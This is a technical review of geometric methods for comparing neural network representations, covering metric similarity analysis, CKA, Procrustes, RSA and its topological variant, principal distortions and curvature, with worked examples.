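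On XOR, networks with one and two hidden layers performed about equally well, but their hidden geometries differed. The deeper network made the angles binary in its first hidden layer, while the shallower one combined that step with the XOR computation. When the researchers added noise to the angles during training, the network stretched the boundaries less, and its output changed more gradually from one answer to the other, close to the correct probability given the noise.

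Pellegrino and Chadwick studied recurrent networks, whose state feeds back into itself, so G changes over time. They proved that if the inputs lie on an m-dimensional manifold, the states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra dimension. In one task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered, and had to report the sign of that signal at the end. Early on, G was about equally large for both signals. By the time of the answer, G's entry for the irrelevant signal had shrunk, and the network had stretched the relevant signal around zero, where the correct answer changes. In another task, the network had to remember two angles and recall them in order. Its states formed a torus that kept its shape during the delay, and during recall the network compressed whichever angle it was not reporting.

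This kind of stretching is clearly related to the task, so it is reasonable to compare G across networks. However, Pellegrino and Chadwick caution that networks with different architectures can have the same metric. Two networks with equal G respond to small input changes in matching ways, but they may do so through different connections.

### From two pullback metrics to one distance

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino proposed metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares two networks' pullback metrics point by point and averages the result over the input manifold. Let G₁ and G₂ be the two matrices at one input. The first step is to find the generalised eigenvalues of the pair, which are the numbers λ that satisfy

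G₁v = λG₂v

for some nonzero tangent vector v. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ = vᵀG₁v / vᵀG₂v, the squared length that the first network gives to v divided by the squared length that the second gives to it. Over all directions, this ratio is never larger than the largest eigenvalue, λmax, or smaller than the smallest, λmin. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino define the spectral ratio distance as

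d = 1 − √(λmin/λmax).

The square root converts squared lengths into lengths. The MSA distance is the average of d over the input manifold, with each region weighted by its volume, and it lies between 0 and 1. The MSA similarity is one minus this distance.

A network whose G is diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, doubles lengths along the first variable and preserves them along the second. Relative to the identity, its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so d = 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. Relative to diag(1, 4), which doubles lengths along the second variable instead, its eigenvalues are 4 and ¼, so d = 1 − √(1/16) = 0.75. The two networks stretch different variables, so they are further from each other than either is from the identity.

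MSA does not depend on rotations of the activations, because these leave G unchanged. It also doesn't depend on the coordinates of the input manifold, although the entries of G do. A change of coordinates with Jacobian B turns G₁ and G₂ into BᵀG₁B and BᵀG₂B, so the equation becomes BᵀG₁Bw = λBᵀG₂Bw. Bᵀ cancels from both sides, and setting v = Bw gives the original equation G₁v = λG₂v, so the solutions λ are the same. MSA doesn't depend on the scale of the activations either. For example, tripling all of the first network's activations multiplies every λ by 9, which leaves λmin/λmax unchanged.

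The spectral ratio d = 1 − e^(−h/2) is a rescaled version of the older Hilbert distance h = log(λmax/λmin). Another candidate is the affine-invariant distance √(Σ log²λᵢ), which Shahbazi and colleagues applied to matrices of similarities between inputs. Here it applies to the much smaller matrix G. The table compares four matrices with the identity and lists √det G, the factor by which the network magnifies small areas.

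| G | Area factor | Spectral ratio | Hilbert distance | Affine-invariant distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| diag(2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| diag(8, 2) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.19 |
| diag(4, ¼) | 1 | 0.75 | 2.77 | 1.96 |

The affine-invariant distance depends on both overall size and shape, so it separates diag(8, 2) from diag(4, 1), which the other two distances do not distinguish. It also uses every eigenvalue, unlike the spectral ratio distance, which is 0.5 from the identity for both diag(4, 1, 1) and diag(4, 4, 1), although the first stretches one direction and the second stretches two. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino chose the spectral ratio because it is bounded and ignores scale, and they note that MSA also works with the alternatives.

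Dividing by the smallest eigenvalue causes problems when networks compress a variable almost completely, as the recurrent networks above did. Suppose one network shrinks lengths along an irrelevant variable to 1/100 and another to 1/1,000, and both preserve lengths along the relevant one. The two networks do the same thing for most purposes, but the eigenvalues are 1 and 100, and the distance between the networks is 0.9. If one network collapses the variable entirely and the other does not, the distance reaches its maximum of 1. If both collapse it, λ is undefined in that direction.

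MSA therefore assumes that G has only positive eigenvalues. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* handles the collapsed case for a single network by merging all points at distance zero from one another, and proves that the merged points form a smooth manifold. This method does not immediately extend to comparing two networks, because they may merge different points and so have no common manifold on which to compare them.

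### Rich and lazy networks

The main test of MSA uses networks known to learn in different ways. Small initial weights produce the rich regime, in which the hidden layer learns features of the task. Large initial weights produce the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point and most of the learning happens in the output weights. When Brandon and colleagues withheld part of the torus during training on XOR, only the rich networks gave the right answers on that part.

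Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 tanh units to classify points on a plane. The classes were equal sectors of a disc, and a fixed linear map embedded the plane in a 100-dimensional input space. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the rich networks and 10 in the lazy ones. The hidden layers of the rich and lazy networks looked similar in plots of their first principal components and were nearly identical under Procrustes analysis. Their similarity under MSA was low, well below the range for networks of the same regime trained from different seeds.

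Maps of the spectral ratio showed that most of the disagreement lay near the class boundaries, where the rich networks had stretched the plane. The two geometries were closer near the class centres. Lazy networks kept much of their initial geometry, which depended on the seed. Rich networks start with small weights, which keep the inputs to tanh small. In that range tanh is close to the identity function, so G is roughly a constant multiple of the identity matrix before training. Lazy networks start with large weights, which push most tanh units to their limits of −1 or 1, where they barely respond to small changes. Their initial G therefore depends on which units are near the middle of their range.

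The networks were trained only on points inside the disc, but the main similarity scores cover the whole square around it, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The corners make up about a fifth of the square's area, so part of each score reflects behaviour on inputs unlike any in training. However, the maps limited to the disc show that the difference at class boundaries does not depend on the corners.

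The researchers then varied the regime, the number of classes (two or five) and the random seed. MSA similarity fell in fairly even steps as the networks differed in more of these respects. The other measures showed only small differences between rich and lazy networks, and some gave high scores to pairs that had the least in common.

The rank correlations show a smaller advantage for MSA than the scores themselves do. When the settings were varied one level at a time, Procrustes, RSA and a nonlinear version of CKA put the comparisons in exactly the same order as MSA. Only CCA and linear regression ordered them differently, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.8. So the measures based on straight-line distances did respond to the difference between regimes, but their scores stayed in a narrow range near 1, and a researcher who took a Procrustes score of almost 1 to mean that two networks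 compute alike would be misled. The experiment shows that MSA has a more useful scale on this task, but gives much weaker support to the idea that it detects something the other measures miss altogether.

### A memory task in two architectures

A second experiment compares recurrent networks with state-space models, which update their internal state by linear equations. The one tested had two linear blocks joined by a nonlinear function. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained both kinds of model to take in two angles in sequence, hold them for a variable delay and reproduce them in order after a cue. The inputs again form a torus.

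They first used MSA to compare each model's geometry at different times. The recurrent network kept a similar geometry throughout the delay, but the state-space model did not, possibly because linear dynamics cannot hold a whole ring or torus of states in place. A linear model may instead store the angles in a pattern that keeps rotating, which can skew the geometry. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

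The comparison of the two architectures treats time as a third coordinate alongside the two angles, so G is a 3 × 3 matrix. Its entries for time measure how fast the state moves, so the comparison covers the dynamics as well as the shape of the torus. MSA grouped networks of the same architecture across seeds and separated trained networks from untrained ones.

The other two measures each failed to show one of these distinctions clearly. RSA rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models. Dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear model to each network's trajectories and compares the fitted models, rated untrained recurrent networks as the closest match to trained state-space models. MSA's rank correlation with each of these measures was 0.8, while their correlation with each other was 0.4. MSA therefore ordered the networks differently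 from RSA, which it had not done in the rich and lazy experiment.

In both experiments, a measure counts as good if its scores follow the settings that the researchers varied. This test is sensible for telling trained from untrained networks but less reliable for comparing architectures, because a recurrent network and a state-space model that reproduce the same angles might have learned the same method. A high similarity score would then be correct. The two networks' different behaviour during the delay suggests that they learned different methods, but that evidence also comes from MSA.

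### Fisher information and larger models

Some networks produce a probability distribution instead of a single activation vector. MSA extends to them by replacing G with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a distribution p changes as its parameters change. The matrix is the average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ over samples drawn from p, where ∇log p is the gradient of log p with respect to the parameters. It defines a Riemannian metric on the space of parameters as long as different parameters give distinguishable distributions.

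Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate this with the Gaussian distribution and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, using the mean and standard deviation σ as coordinates for both. The Fisher matrices are diag(1, 2)/σ² for the Gaussian and diag(2, 1)/σ² for the Laplace. An observation from the Laplace distribution therefore carries twice as much information about the mean as one from the Gaussian, but half as much about the standard deviation. The generalised eigenvalues are ½ and 2 everywhere, so the MSA distance is exactly 0.5.

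This distance has a statistical meaning because Fisher information sets a lower limit, the Cramér–Rao bound, on the variance of any unbiased estimate. Suppose we estimate some function of the mean and standard deviation, and compare this limit under the two distributions. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that at each point the ratio of the two limits lies within a factor of 1/(1 − d) of √(λminλmax). Here √(λminλmax) is 1 and d is 0.5, so the ratio lies between ½ and 2 for every such function.

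They applied the method to Stable Diffusion XL, a model that turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. They built a two-dimensional manifold of prompts by interpolating between the numerical embeddings of four texts, and estimated the Fisher matrix at 20 moments during generation. The geometry changed as the image formed. It also changed steadily as the guidance level varied from 1, which means no extra guidance, to 8.5. Higher guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. The researchers had no known answer to check these results against, and present them mainly as a demonstration that MSA can handle a model of this size.

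The manifold on which photographs lie is unknown, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino constructed a curved patch of images to apply MSA to ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. They encoded three ImageNet photographs with an autoencoder, mixed the codes in varying proportions, and decoded the mixtures into new images. On this patch, the geometry measured by MSA changed progressively from layer to layer, though other photographs could give a different result. MSA also requires the networks' derivatives, so researchers who have only activation vectors must first fit a smooth model to them.

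### Local magnification

MSA computes λmin/λmax separately at every input, so it ignores rescaling that varies from one input to another as well as overall scale. If one network multiplies all lengths by 10 near a class boundary and preserves them elsewhere, its MSA distance from a network that preserves lengths everywhere is zero. Such rescalings, which change lengths but keep angles, are called conformal. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino regard this invariance as a natural extension of ignoring scale, and they point out that it makes MSA uninformative for one-dimensional manifolds. There G is a single number, so λmin and λmax are equal and the distance is always zero, including the distance between the circle network before and after training.

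The invariance matters only if networks use local magnification, and *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that they do. The paper measures magnification with the volume element, √det G, which is the factor by which a layer magnifies small areas or volumes of input space. The idea goes back to Amari and Wu, who improved support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by deliberately enlarging the space near the decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues asked whether ordinary training also enlarges this space.

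The baseline is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights. Its volume element depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so it has no connection with the task. In experiments, networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units learned to separate points on either side of a wavy line. The volume element developed peaks near the line during training, and with 250 units the peaks followed it closely.

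The same pattern appeared in image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the researchers blended one image into another, such as a 7 into a 6, and measured the volume element along the way. It had no clear structure before training, but afterwards it was largest near the middle, roughly where the network's answer switched. Results were similar for ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 92% test accuracy. This network maps 3,072 pixel values to 512 units, so G has many zero eigenvalues, and the researchers multiplied only the nonzero ones. The contrast between boundary and surroundings grew with depth. Magnification follows the network's decisions rather than the true categories, since it also appeared at boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, but not in regions between three correctly classified images of one class.

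The effect can also appear in networks trained without labels. A ResNet trained with Barlow Twins, a method that learns from altered copies of unlabelled images, showed magnification near the boundaries of a simple classifier fitted afterwards. A ResNet trained with SimCLR, another such method, showed no clear pattern. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suggest that straight-line distances may be the wrong basis for measuring SimCLR's geometry, because it rescales its activation vectors to a fixed length.

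For real images, these results come from lines and triangles through pixel space, which pass through blends, such as one of a horse and a frog, that do not look like any photograph. As a partial check, the researchers used ambiguous digits drawn by a generative model and found that the volume element was larger on average at these digits than at clean test digits. It is also unknown whether magnification helps a network generalise. Too much could make the network oversensitive to small changes in its input.

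How much of this MSA misses depends on whether a network stretches the input equally in all directions. Near a single boundary, a network probably stretches inputs more across the boundary than along it. If it doubles lengths only across the boundary, G is diag(4, 1), small areas double, and the spectral ratio distance from an unstretched network is 0.5, so MSA detects the change. If two boundaries cross at right angles and the network doubles lengths across both, then at the crossing G is diag(4, 4), small areas quadruple, and the distance is 0. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the largest volume elements where several boundaries meet, so MSA may give its lowest distances in some of the places that training has magnified most.

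The volume element has the opposite weakness. It is 1 for diag(4, ¼), a strong distortion that preserves area, and it drops to zero when a network collapses any direction, however much it stretches the others. In the rich networks, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also measured the trace of G, which sums the stretching in all directions, and it rose along the class boundaries more clearly than the volume element did. Using the affine-invariant distance in MSA would restore local magnification to the comparison, but the score would then depend on the overall scale of the activations. First dividing each network's G by its average size over the manifold would remove that dependence and keep the local variation.

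### Distortions on which networks disagree

Related work looks for the changes to a single image that best reveal how networks differ. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino et al., 2017) uses the Fisher information matrix of a vision model to predict which distortions of an image people would notice most and least. The predicted distortions are the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, respectively. If a model's response is its activation vector plus Gaussian noise of equal size in every unit, the Fisher matrix is proportional to JᵀJ, which is again the pullback metric, now with every pixel as a coordinate.

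Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, adapted the approach to comparisons between models. Let s_A(u) = √(uᵀG_A u) be the sensitivity of model A to a small distortion u, and define s_B in the same way for model B. For two distortions u and v, the disagreement between the models is

m = |log(s_A(u)/s_A(v)) − log(s_B(u)/s_B(v))|.

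The quantity m is large if A is much more sensitive to u than to v and B is not. For two models, the distortions that maximise m are the generalised eigenvectors belonging to λmax and λmin. At this maximum, m equals ½ log(λmax/λmin), which is half the Hilbert distance, and the spectral ratio distance is 1 − e^(−m). MSA and the method of Feather and colleagues therefore use the same eigenvalues, but MSA averages a distance over many inputs, whereas Feather and colleagues examine the directions themselves. Neither method is affected by pure magnification at a given input.

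With more than two models, the method picks the two distortions that make the log ratio log(s(u)/s(v)) vary most across the models. Feather and colleagues call these principal distortions, by analogy with principal components. They tested the method on four models of early human vision previously fitted to people's ratings of distorted images. Random distortions produced almost the same log ratio in every model, while the principal distortions clearly separated the models. The researchers then adjusted the strengths of the two distortions for each model until it was equally sensitive to both. For two of the four models, only one of the adjusted distortions was visible, which suggests that those models describe human vision poorly. This was an informal inspection, not an experiment with human subjects.

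Comparing trained image classifiers is more informative about whether networks learn the same features. Feather and colleagues compared several layers of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, with several layers of ResNet50, a later and much deeper one, both trained on ImageNet. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in textured, high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth areas such as plain backgrounds. The same contrast appeared across three AlexNets and three ResNet50s trained from different random weights, so it is due to the architectures rather than to a particular training run.

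In Stylized ImageNet, photographs keep their content but take on the texture of other images. Training on it is meant to make networks rely less on texture. When Feather and colleagues added networks trained this way, the principal distortions still separated AlexNets from ResNet50s. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with small changes designed to fool it, had a much larger effect. In a set that included adversarially trained networks, the principal distortions separated networks by training instead of by architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

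Principal distortions are chosen to make the models disagree, so the size of m is a poor measure of how much they differ in a typical direction. Most directions in pixel space lead away from natural photographs, whereas MSA considers only directions along a chosen manifold of inputs. Two classifiers could respond alike to every realistic change of pose or lighting and still differ greatly on faint noise. The sensitivities are exact only for infinitesimal distortions, and a strongly nonlinear network may respond differently to a distortion large enough to see.

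## Where CKA and the pullback metric agree and disagree

Procrustes distance and CKA depend on straight-line distances between activation vectors, whereas MSA depends only on the pullback metric G. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino proved that the two kinds of measure can disagree as strongly as possible. They constructed pairs of layers with the same G whose Procrustes distance approaches its maximum, and other pairs whose Procrustes distance approaches zero while their MSA distance approaches 1. They also found that CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which treats only nearby activation vectors as similar, reduces to a formula in the two layers' pullback metrics when the kernel is very narrow.

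### A plane and a wound cylinder

Let the inputs be points (x₁, x₂) of a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One layer stretches the square into a long flat sheet, and the other wraps that sheet around a cylinder of radius 1:

plane: (kπx₁, x₂, 0)

cylinder: (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂)

Here k is a positive integer. The sheet is 2kπ long and the cylinder's circumference is 2π, so the sheet wraps around the cylinder exactly k times. Rolling does not stretch the sheet, so both layers have G = diag(k²π², 1) at every input, and the MSA distance is 0 for every k.

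The scaled Procrustes distance allows a change of size as well as a rotation, and equals √(1 − s²), where s is the Procrustes cosine. Averaged over the square, the squared length of an activation vector is (k²π² + 1)/3 for the plane and 4/3 for the cylinder. Of the nine products between a unit of one layer and a unit of the other, only two have a nonzero average. The average of kπx₁ sin(kπx₁) is 1 or −1, depending on k, and the average of x₂² is 1/3. The nuclear norm is therefore 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, which gives s = 2/√(k²π² + 1) and

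distance = √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)).

This is about 0.80 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 2 and 0.98 for k = 3, and tends to 1 as k grows. The layers are also dissimilar under linear CKA, which is 0.43 for k = 1 and 0.05 for k = 3.

The difference affects the next layer of a network because that layer starts by computing weighted sums. A linear readout recovers x₁ exactly from the plane. From the cylinder, the best linear readout uses the sine unit and explains only 6/(k²π²) of the variance of x₁, which is 61% for k = 1 and 7% for k = 3. The cylinder is better for other tasks, such as classifying points by the sign of sin 3πx₁. A single flat cut through the cylinder with k = 3 separates the two classes, whereas on the plane they form six alternating stripes.

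Rolling the sheet also loses information when k is 2 or more, because the sheet then overlaps itself. With k = 3, each activation vector on the cylinder corresponds to three different inputs, and no later layer can distinguish them, however nonlinear it is. G doesn't capture this loss because it describes only how a layer treats neighbouring inputs. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge the overlap and point out that a tightly rolled spiral would avoid it, though the algebra would be messier. MSA's result is reasonable for the spiral if we want to know how the layer has warped its inputs, since a nonlinear layer could unroll it. But an MSA distance of 0 is hard to defend for the overlapping cylinder, except as a comparison of local sensitivity.

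### Small, steep ripples

In the opposite example, the inputs lie between 0 and 1. One layer copies them, as (x₁, x₂, 0), and the other adds small ripples:

(x₁ + ε cos²(x₁/ε), x₂ + ε sin²(x₂/ε²), 0)

No activation vector moves by more than √2 ε, so the Procrustes distance tends to 0 as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.01 the scaled distance is about 0.01. But the ripples along x₂ are steep. The derivative of the second unit with respect to x₂ is 1 + sin(2x₂/ε²)/ε, which ranges from −99 to 101 when ε = 0.01, while the derivative of the first unit with respect to x₁ stays between 0 and 2. At most inputs the rippled layer therefore stretches x₂ far more than x₁. The bounds in Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's proof imply an MSA distance of at least 0.67 for ε = 0.01 and at least 0.96 for ε = 0.0001.

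The Procrustes result is usually more useful here. A linear readout's outputs on the two layers differ by at most √2 ε times the size of its weights, and a similar bound holds for any later layer that doesn't greatly magnify small differences. Noise of size 0.01 in the activations would hide the ripples completely. MSA correctly detects that a tiny change in x₂ can move the activations much further than the change itself, but the extra movement never exceeds ε. This movement would matter if later layers amplified it, or if a researcher wanted the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which the ripples would dominate.

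For recorded data, researchers must fit a smooth model to the activations before they can compute G. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino proved that, under mild conditions, a small error in the fitted Jacobian causes only a small error in MSA. But as the ripples show, a small error in the fitted activations does not guarantee a small error in MSA.

### CKA with a narrow kernel

Both disagreements depend on scale. From close up the cylinder is indistinguishable from the plane, and from far away the ripples disappear. CKA has a version with an adjustable scale, which replaces the dot product of two activation vectors a and b with the Gaussian kernel

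k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2α²).

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for vectors much further apart than the width α. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the width controls how much small distances count relative to large ones. CKA centres the two layers' tables of kernel values and then compares them.

With densely sampled inputs, the numerator of CKA is the average of k₁(p, p′)k₂(p, p′) over all pairs of inputs p and p′, plus corrections from the centring. The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two networks. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino derived what happens as α tends to 0.

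When α is tiny, the product of the kernels is negligible unless p and p′ are close together. On an m-dimensional manifold, the share of pairs that are close enough is proportional to αᵐ. The centring corrections multiply two averages of this size, so they are proportional to α²ᵐ and become negligible by comparison. For m = 2 and α = 0.01, αᵐ is 1/10,000 and α²ᵐ is 1/100,000,000.

For nearby pairs, a Taylor expansion replaces each representation with its linear approximation, so the squared distance between the activations is about δᵀGδ, where δ is the small step from p to p′. Multiplying the two kernels adds their exponents. With u = δ/α and Ḡ = (G₁ + G₂)/2, the product becomes

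k₁k₂ ≈ exp(−δᵀ(G₁ + G₂)δ/2α²) = exp(−uᵀḠu).

What remains is to add up this bell-shaped function over all steps u. Its integral is a standard one, π^(m/2)/√det Ḡ. In one dimension this is the area under a bell curve, which becomes narrower as Ḡ grows, because fewer neighbours then fall within the kernel's width. The same calculation for each network on its own gives the denominator of CKA. The powers of α and π cancel, leaving

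CKA → ∫ (det Ḡ)^(−½) / √(∫ (det G₁)^(−½) × ∫ (det G₂)^(−½)),

where the integrals run over the input manifold.

This limit equals 1 only if G₁ and G₂ are the same at every input, because det Ḡ exceeds √(det G₁ det G₂) wherever they differ. A perfect score therefore implies an MSA distance of 0. An MSA distance of 0 does not imply a perfect score, because narrow-kernel CKA is also sensitive to magnification that is equal in all directions, and MSA is not. Narrow-kernel CKA therefore remains informative on one-dimensional manifolds, where all magnification is of this kind.

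The formula also gives the least weight to regions that the networks stretch most. If both networks double all lengths in part of a two-dimensional manifold, det Ḡ there rises by a factor of 16 and the region's weight falls to a quarter. Since training tends to stretch regions near class boundaries, narrow-kernel CKA would give less weight to disagreements there, such as the one between rich and lazy networks.

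For the plane and the cylinder wound once, CKA tends to 1 as the kernel narrows, although linear CKA is 0.43. When the cylinder is wound three times, inputs a full turn apart have identical activations and so count as neighbours. This triples the cylinder's own integral in the denominator, and CKA tends to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The overlap therefore lowers narrow-kernel CKA but doesn't affect MSA.

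The order of the two limits matters in practice. If the kernel shrinks while the sample stays fixed, both tables approach the identity matrix, and CKA tends to 1 for any two layers that give every input its own activation vector. The sample must therefore be dense enough for each input to have many neighbours within the kernel's width. A thousand inputs spread over a square form a grid of about 32 by 32, but in ten dimensions the same number gives only about two per axis. This makes the limit realistic for manifolds built from one or two variables, but not for general collections of photographs.

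### Stretching and magnification

Averaging G₁ and G₂ before taking the determinant discards information about direction. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate this with a network that preserves all lengths, so that G₁ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix I. Suppose that G₂ = diag(c, 1/c) everywhere, which stretches one variable and compresses the other. Then

det Ḡ = ½(1 + c) × ½(1 + 1/c) = (1 + c)²/4c.

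Both networks preserve area, so the denominator is 1 and CKA is 2√c/(1 + c). If G₂ is cI instead, the second network magnifies both variables equally. The numerator is then 2/(1 + c) and the denominator is 1/√c, so CKA is again 2√c/(1 + c). The table shows the result for c = 4, along with the spectral ratio and affine-invariant distances.

| G₂, compared with I | Effect on lengths | Narrow-kernel CKA | Spectral ratio distance | Affine-invariant distance |
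|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, ¼) | Doubles one variable, halves the other | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.96 |
| diag(4, 4) | Doubles both | 0.8 | 0 | 1.96 |

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call the equal CKA values paradoxical and attribute them to the use of an ordinary average, which ignores the curved geometry of the space of positive definite matrices. But the affine-invariant distance, which accounts for that geometry, also gives the two cases the same value. A more likely explanation is that both measures combine changes in size and shape into one number, so a large enough change of one kind can match a change of the other. The spectral ratio avoids this only because it ignores size.

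The tie also depends on using the same kernel width for both networks. Kornblith and colleagues instead set each network's width to a fraction of the median distance between its activation vectors. This cancels uniform magnification, so CKA for diag(4, 4) rises to 1. For diag(4, ¼) on a square patch of inputs, CKA stays near 0.8. So CKA as researchers normally compute it separates the two cases. It can still fail to distinguish stretching from magnification that varies from place to place, because no single change of width can remove such magnification.

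A map of 1/√det Ḡ is also limited as a way to show where two networks disagree. The value at a given input depends on the coordinates of the input manifold, even though the integral does not, so the map would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Maps of the spectral ratio do not depend on that choice.

### Widening the kernel

At the other extreme, the Gaussian kernel adds nothing to linear CKA. Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that the two versions converge as the width grows. Let σ be the width divided by the median distance between activation vectors, and let d be the distance between two vectors, in the same units. When σ is large, the exponent is small and the kernel is approximately

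exp(−d²/2σ²) ≈ 1 − d²/2σ².

Centring removes the constant 1 and turns the table of values −d²/2 into the centred table of dot products, because the squared lengths in ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b cancel. Normalising CKA then cancels the remaining factor 1/σ². The result fails without centring, and Alvarez gives a two-input example in which the Gaussian version is 1 at every width while the linear version is about 0.80.

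The error shrinks like (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance between activation vectors divided by the median distance. A few outliers make ρ large. In very high-dimensional layers, distances tend to be nearly equal, which brings ρ close to 1. Alvarez trained networks on 12 small datasets, 50 times for each dataset and network size, and compared the first hidden layer with a later one. In networks with two hidden layers, the Gaussian and linear versions differed by less than 10% on average once the kernel was at least as wide as the median distance. With kernels a quarter of that width or narrower, the difference exceeded 20% for several datasets and 70% for one, but on other datasets it was small at every width. This may explain why Kornblith and colleagues found little difference between the two kernels in most of their experiments.

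Alvarez later traced the convergence to the geometry of the kernel in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026). A Gaussian kernel equals a dot product in an infinite-dimensional space. As the kernel's width grows, the distances between the data points in that space become proportional to their ordinary straight-line distances. Other methods that rely on those distances should therefore lose their nonlinearity too, and Alvarez proved this for kernel principal component analysis.

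The kernel width in Gaussian CKA therefore sets the scale at which two representations are compared. For the plane and the cylinder wound once, a narrow shared kernel gives a score near 1 and a very wide one gives 0.43. Both scores are correct, but a reported score means little without the kernel width.

### Between local and global distances

Neuroscientists have arrived at a similar adjustable scale through RSA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that CKA is identical to RSA if RSA centres its dissimilarity matrices and compares them by cosine similarity. With a Gaussian kernel k, the dissimilarity between two activation vectors is 2 − 2k. It rises with distance and levels off at 2, so all distances beyond a few kernel widths count as roughly the same. Without centring, the RSA score for three stimuli represented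 in a plane can never fall below 1/3, even when linear CKA is 0.

Topological RSA levels off the distances at both ends. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, transform each dissimilarity d using a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

- 0 if d is at most l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between l and u
- 1 if d is at least u

Replacing the dissimilarities with their ranks and setting the thresholds as percentiles keeps layers or brain regions with different scales comparable. Setting l to 0 and u to the maximum gives ordinary RSA. Bringing the thresholds close together leaves little information beyond which stimuli are neighbours. If both thresholds are low, the comparison is local, and if both are high, it mainly reflects which stimuli are farthest apart.

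Topological RSA has a lower threshold because measurement noise can swamp very small distances. Its upper threshold reflects the idea that once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, separating them further serves little purpose, so large distances may vary between individuals for no functional reason. Narrow-kernel CKA and the pullback metric rely on the small distances that topological RSA discards. Those distances are exact in a network without noise, but may be mostly error in brain recordings.

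Lin and Kriegeskorte placed 40 stimuli along a figure of eight, either flat or bent, and made versions shifted slightly to remove the crossing. Ordinary distance tables grouped the flat shapes together and the bent shapes together. With thresholds l = 0 and u = 0.075, the transformed tables also showed whether the curve crossed itself. The pullback metric cannot detect such a crossing, for the same reason it misses the overlap in the wound cylinder.

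One test of the method used functional MRI scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The task was to identify each of eight brain regions in one person by finding the region whose distance table, averaged over the other 23 people, was closest. The most accurate setting was l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, which ignores differences among the smallest 40% and the largest 35% of distances, but many other settings did about as well. Settings close to ordinary RSA did not differ significantly from those that kept mainly neighbour relations. Local settings, with both thresholds low, were significantly worse than either.

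They repeated the test on ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Using the same 62 images, they tried to identify a layer in one copy from the layers of the other nine. At low noise, the topological and geometric settings again performed about equally well. When they added more noise to the dissimilarities, the settings close to ordinary RSA did better, the opposite of what we would expect if thresholds mainly removed noise.

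Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological RSA matches ordinary RSA at these tasks but does not outperform it. This means that intermediate distances alone capture most of what distinguishes one layer or region from another. The local settings performed poorly, but this is limited evidence against the pullback metric. Even the closest pairs among the 62 varied photographs are far apart compared with the infinitesimal steps that G describes, so the experiment did not test geometry at that scale.

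## Comparing curvature and parallel transport

MSA and narrow-kernel CKA compare two networks' pullback metrics directly. Researchers have also compared the curvature of the activation manifolds, which is determined by the pullback metric G = JᵀJ. The curvature at a given input doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the input manifold. Curvature also determines how far a direction turns under parallel transport around a small loop, so measuring this turn is a second way to measure curvature. The curvature and the turn are both harder to estimate than G because they depend on second derivatives of the representation.

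### Curvature within a surface

On a flat sheet, the points at distance r from a centre form a circle of length 2πr. On a sphere, with distances measured along the surface, the circle is shorter, and on a saddle it is longer. The Gaussian curvature K of a surface captures this difference. For small r, the length of the circle is about

2πr(1 − Kr²/6).

A sphere of radius R has Gaussian curvature K = 1/R² everywhere, a saddle has negative K, and a flat sheet has K = 0. A cylinder also has K = 0, because rolling a flat sheet into a cylinder doesn't change any lengths within the sheet.

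Sectional curvature extends this idea to manifolds with more dimensions. Two independent tangent vectors u and v at a point p span a plane. The geodesics that leave p in directions within this plane sweep out a surface, and the sectional curvature K(u, v) is the Gaussian curvature of that surface at p. A 12-dimensional manifold has 66 pairs of coordinate directions at each point, and each pair can have a different curvature. The Riemann curvature tensor, an array with four indices, encodes the sectional curvatures of all planes. A one-dimensional manifold has no such planes, so it has no intrinsic curvature, however much it bends in activation space.

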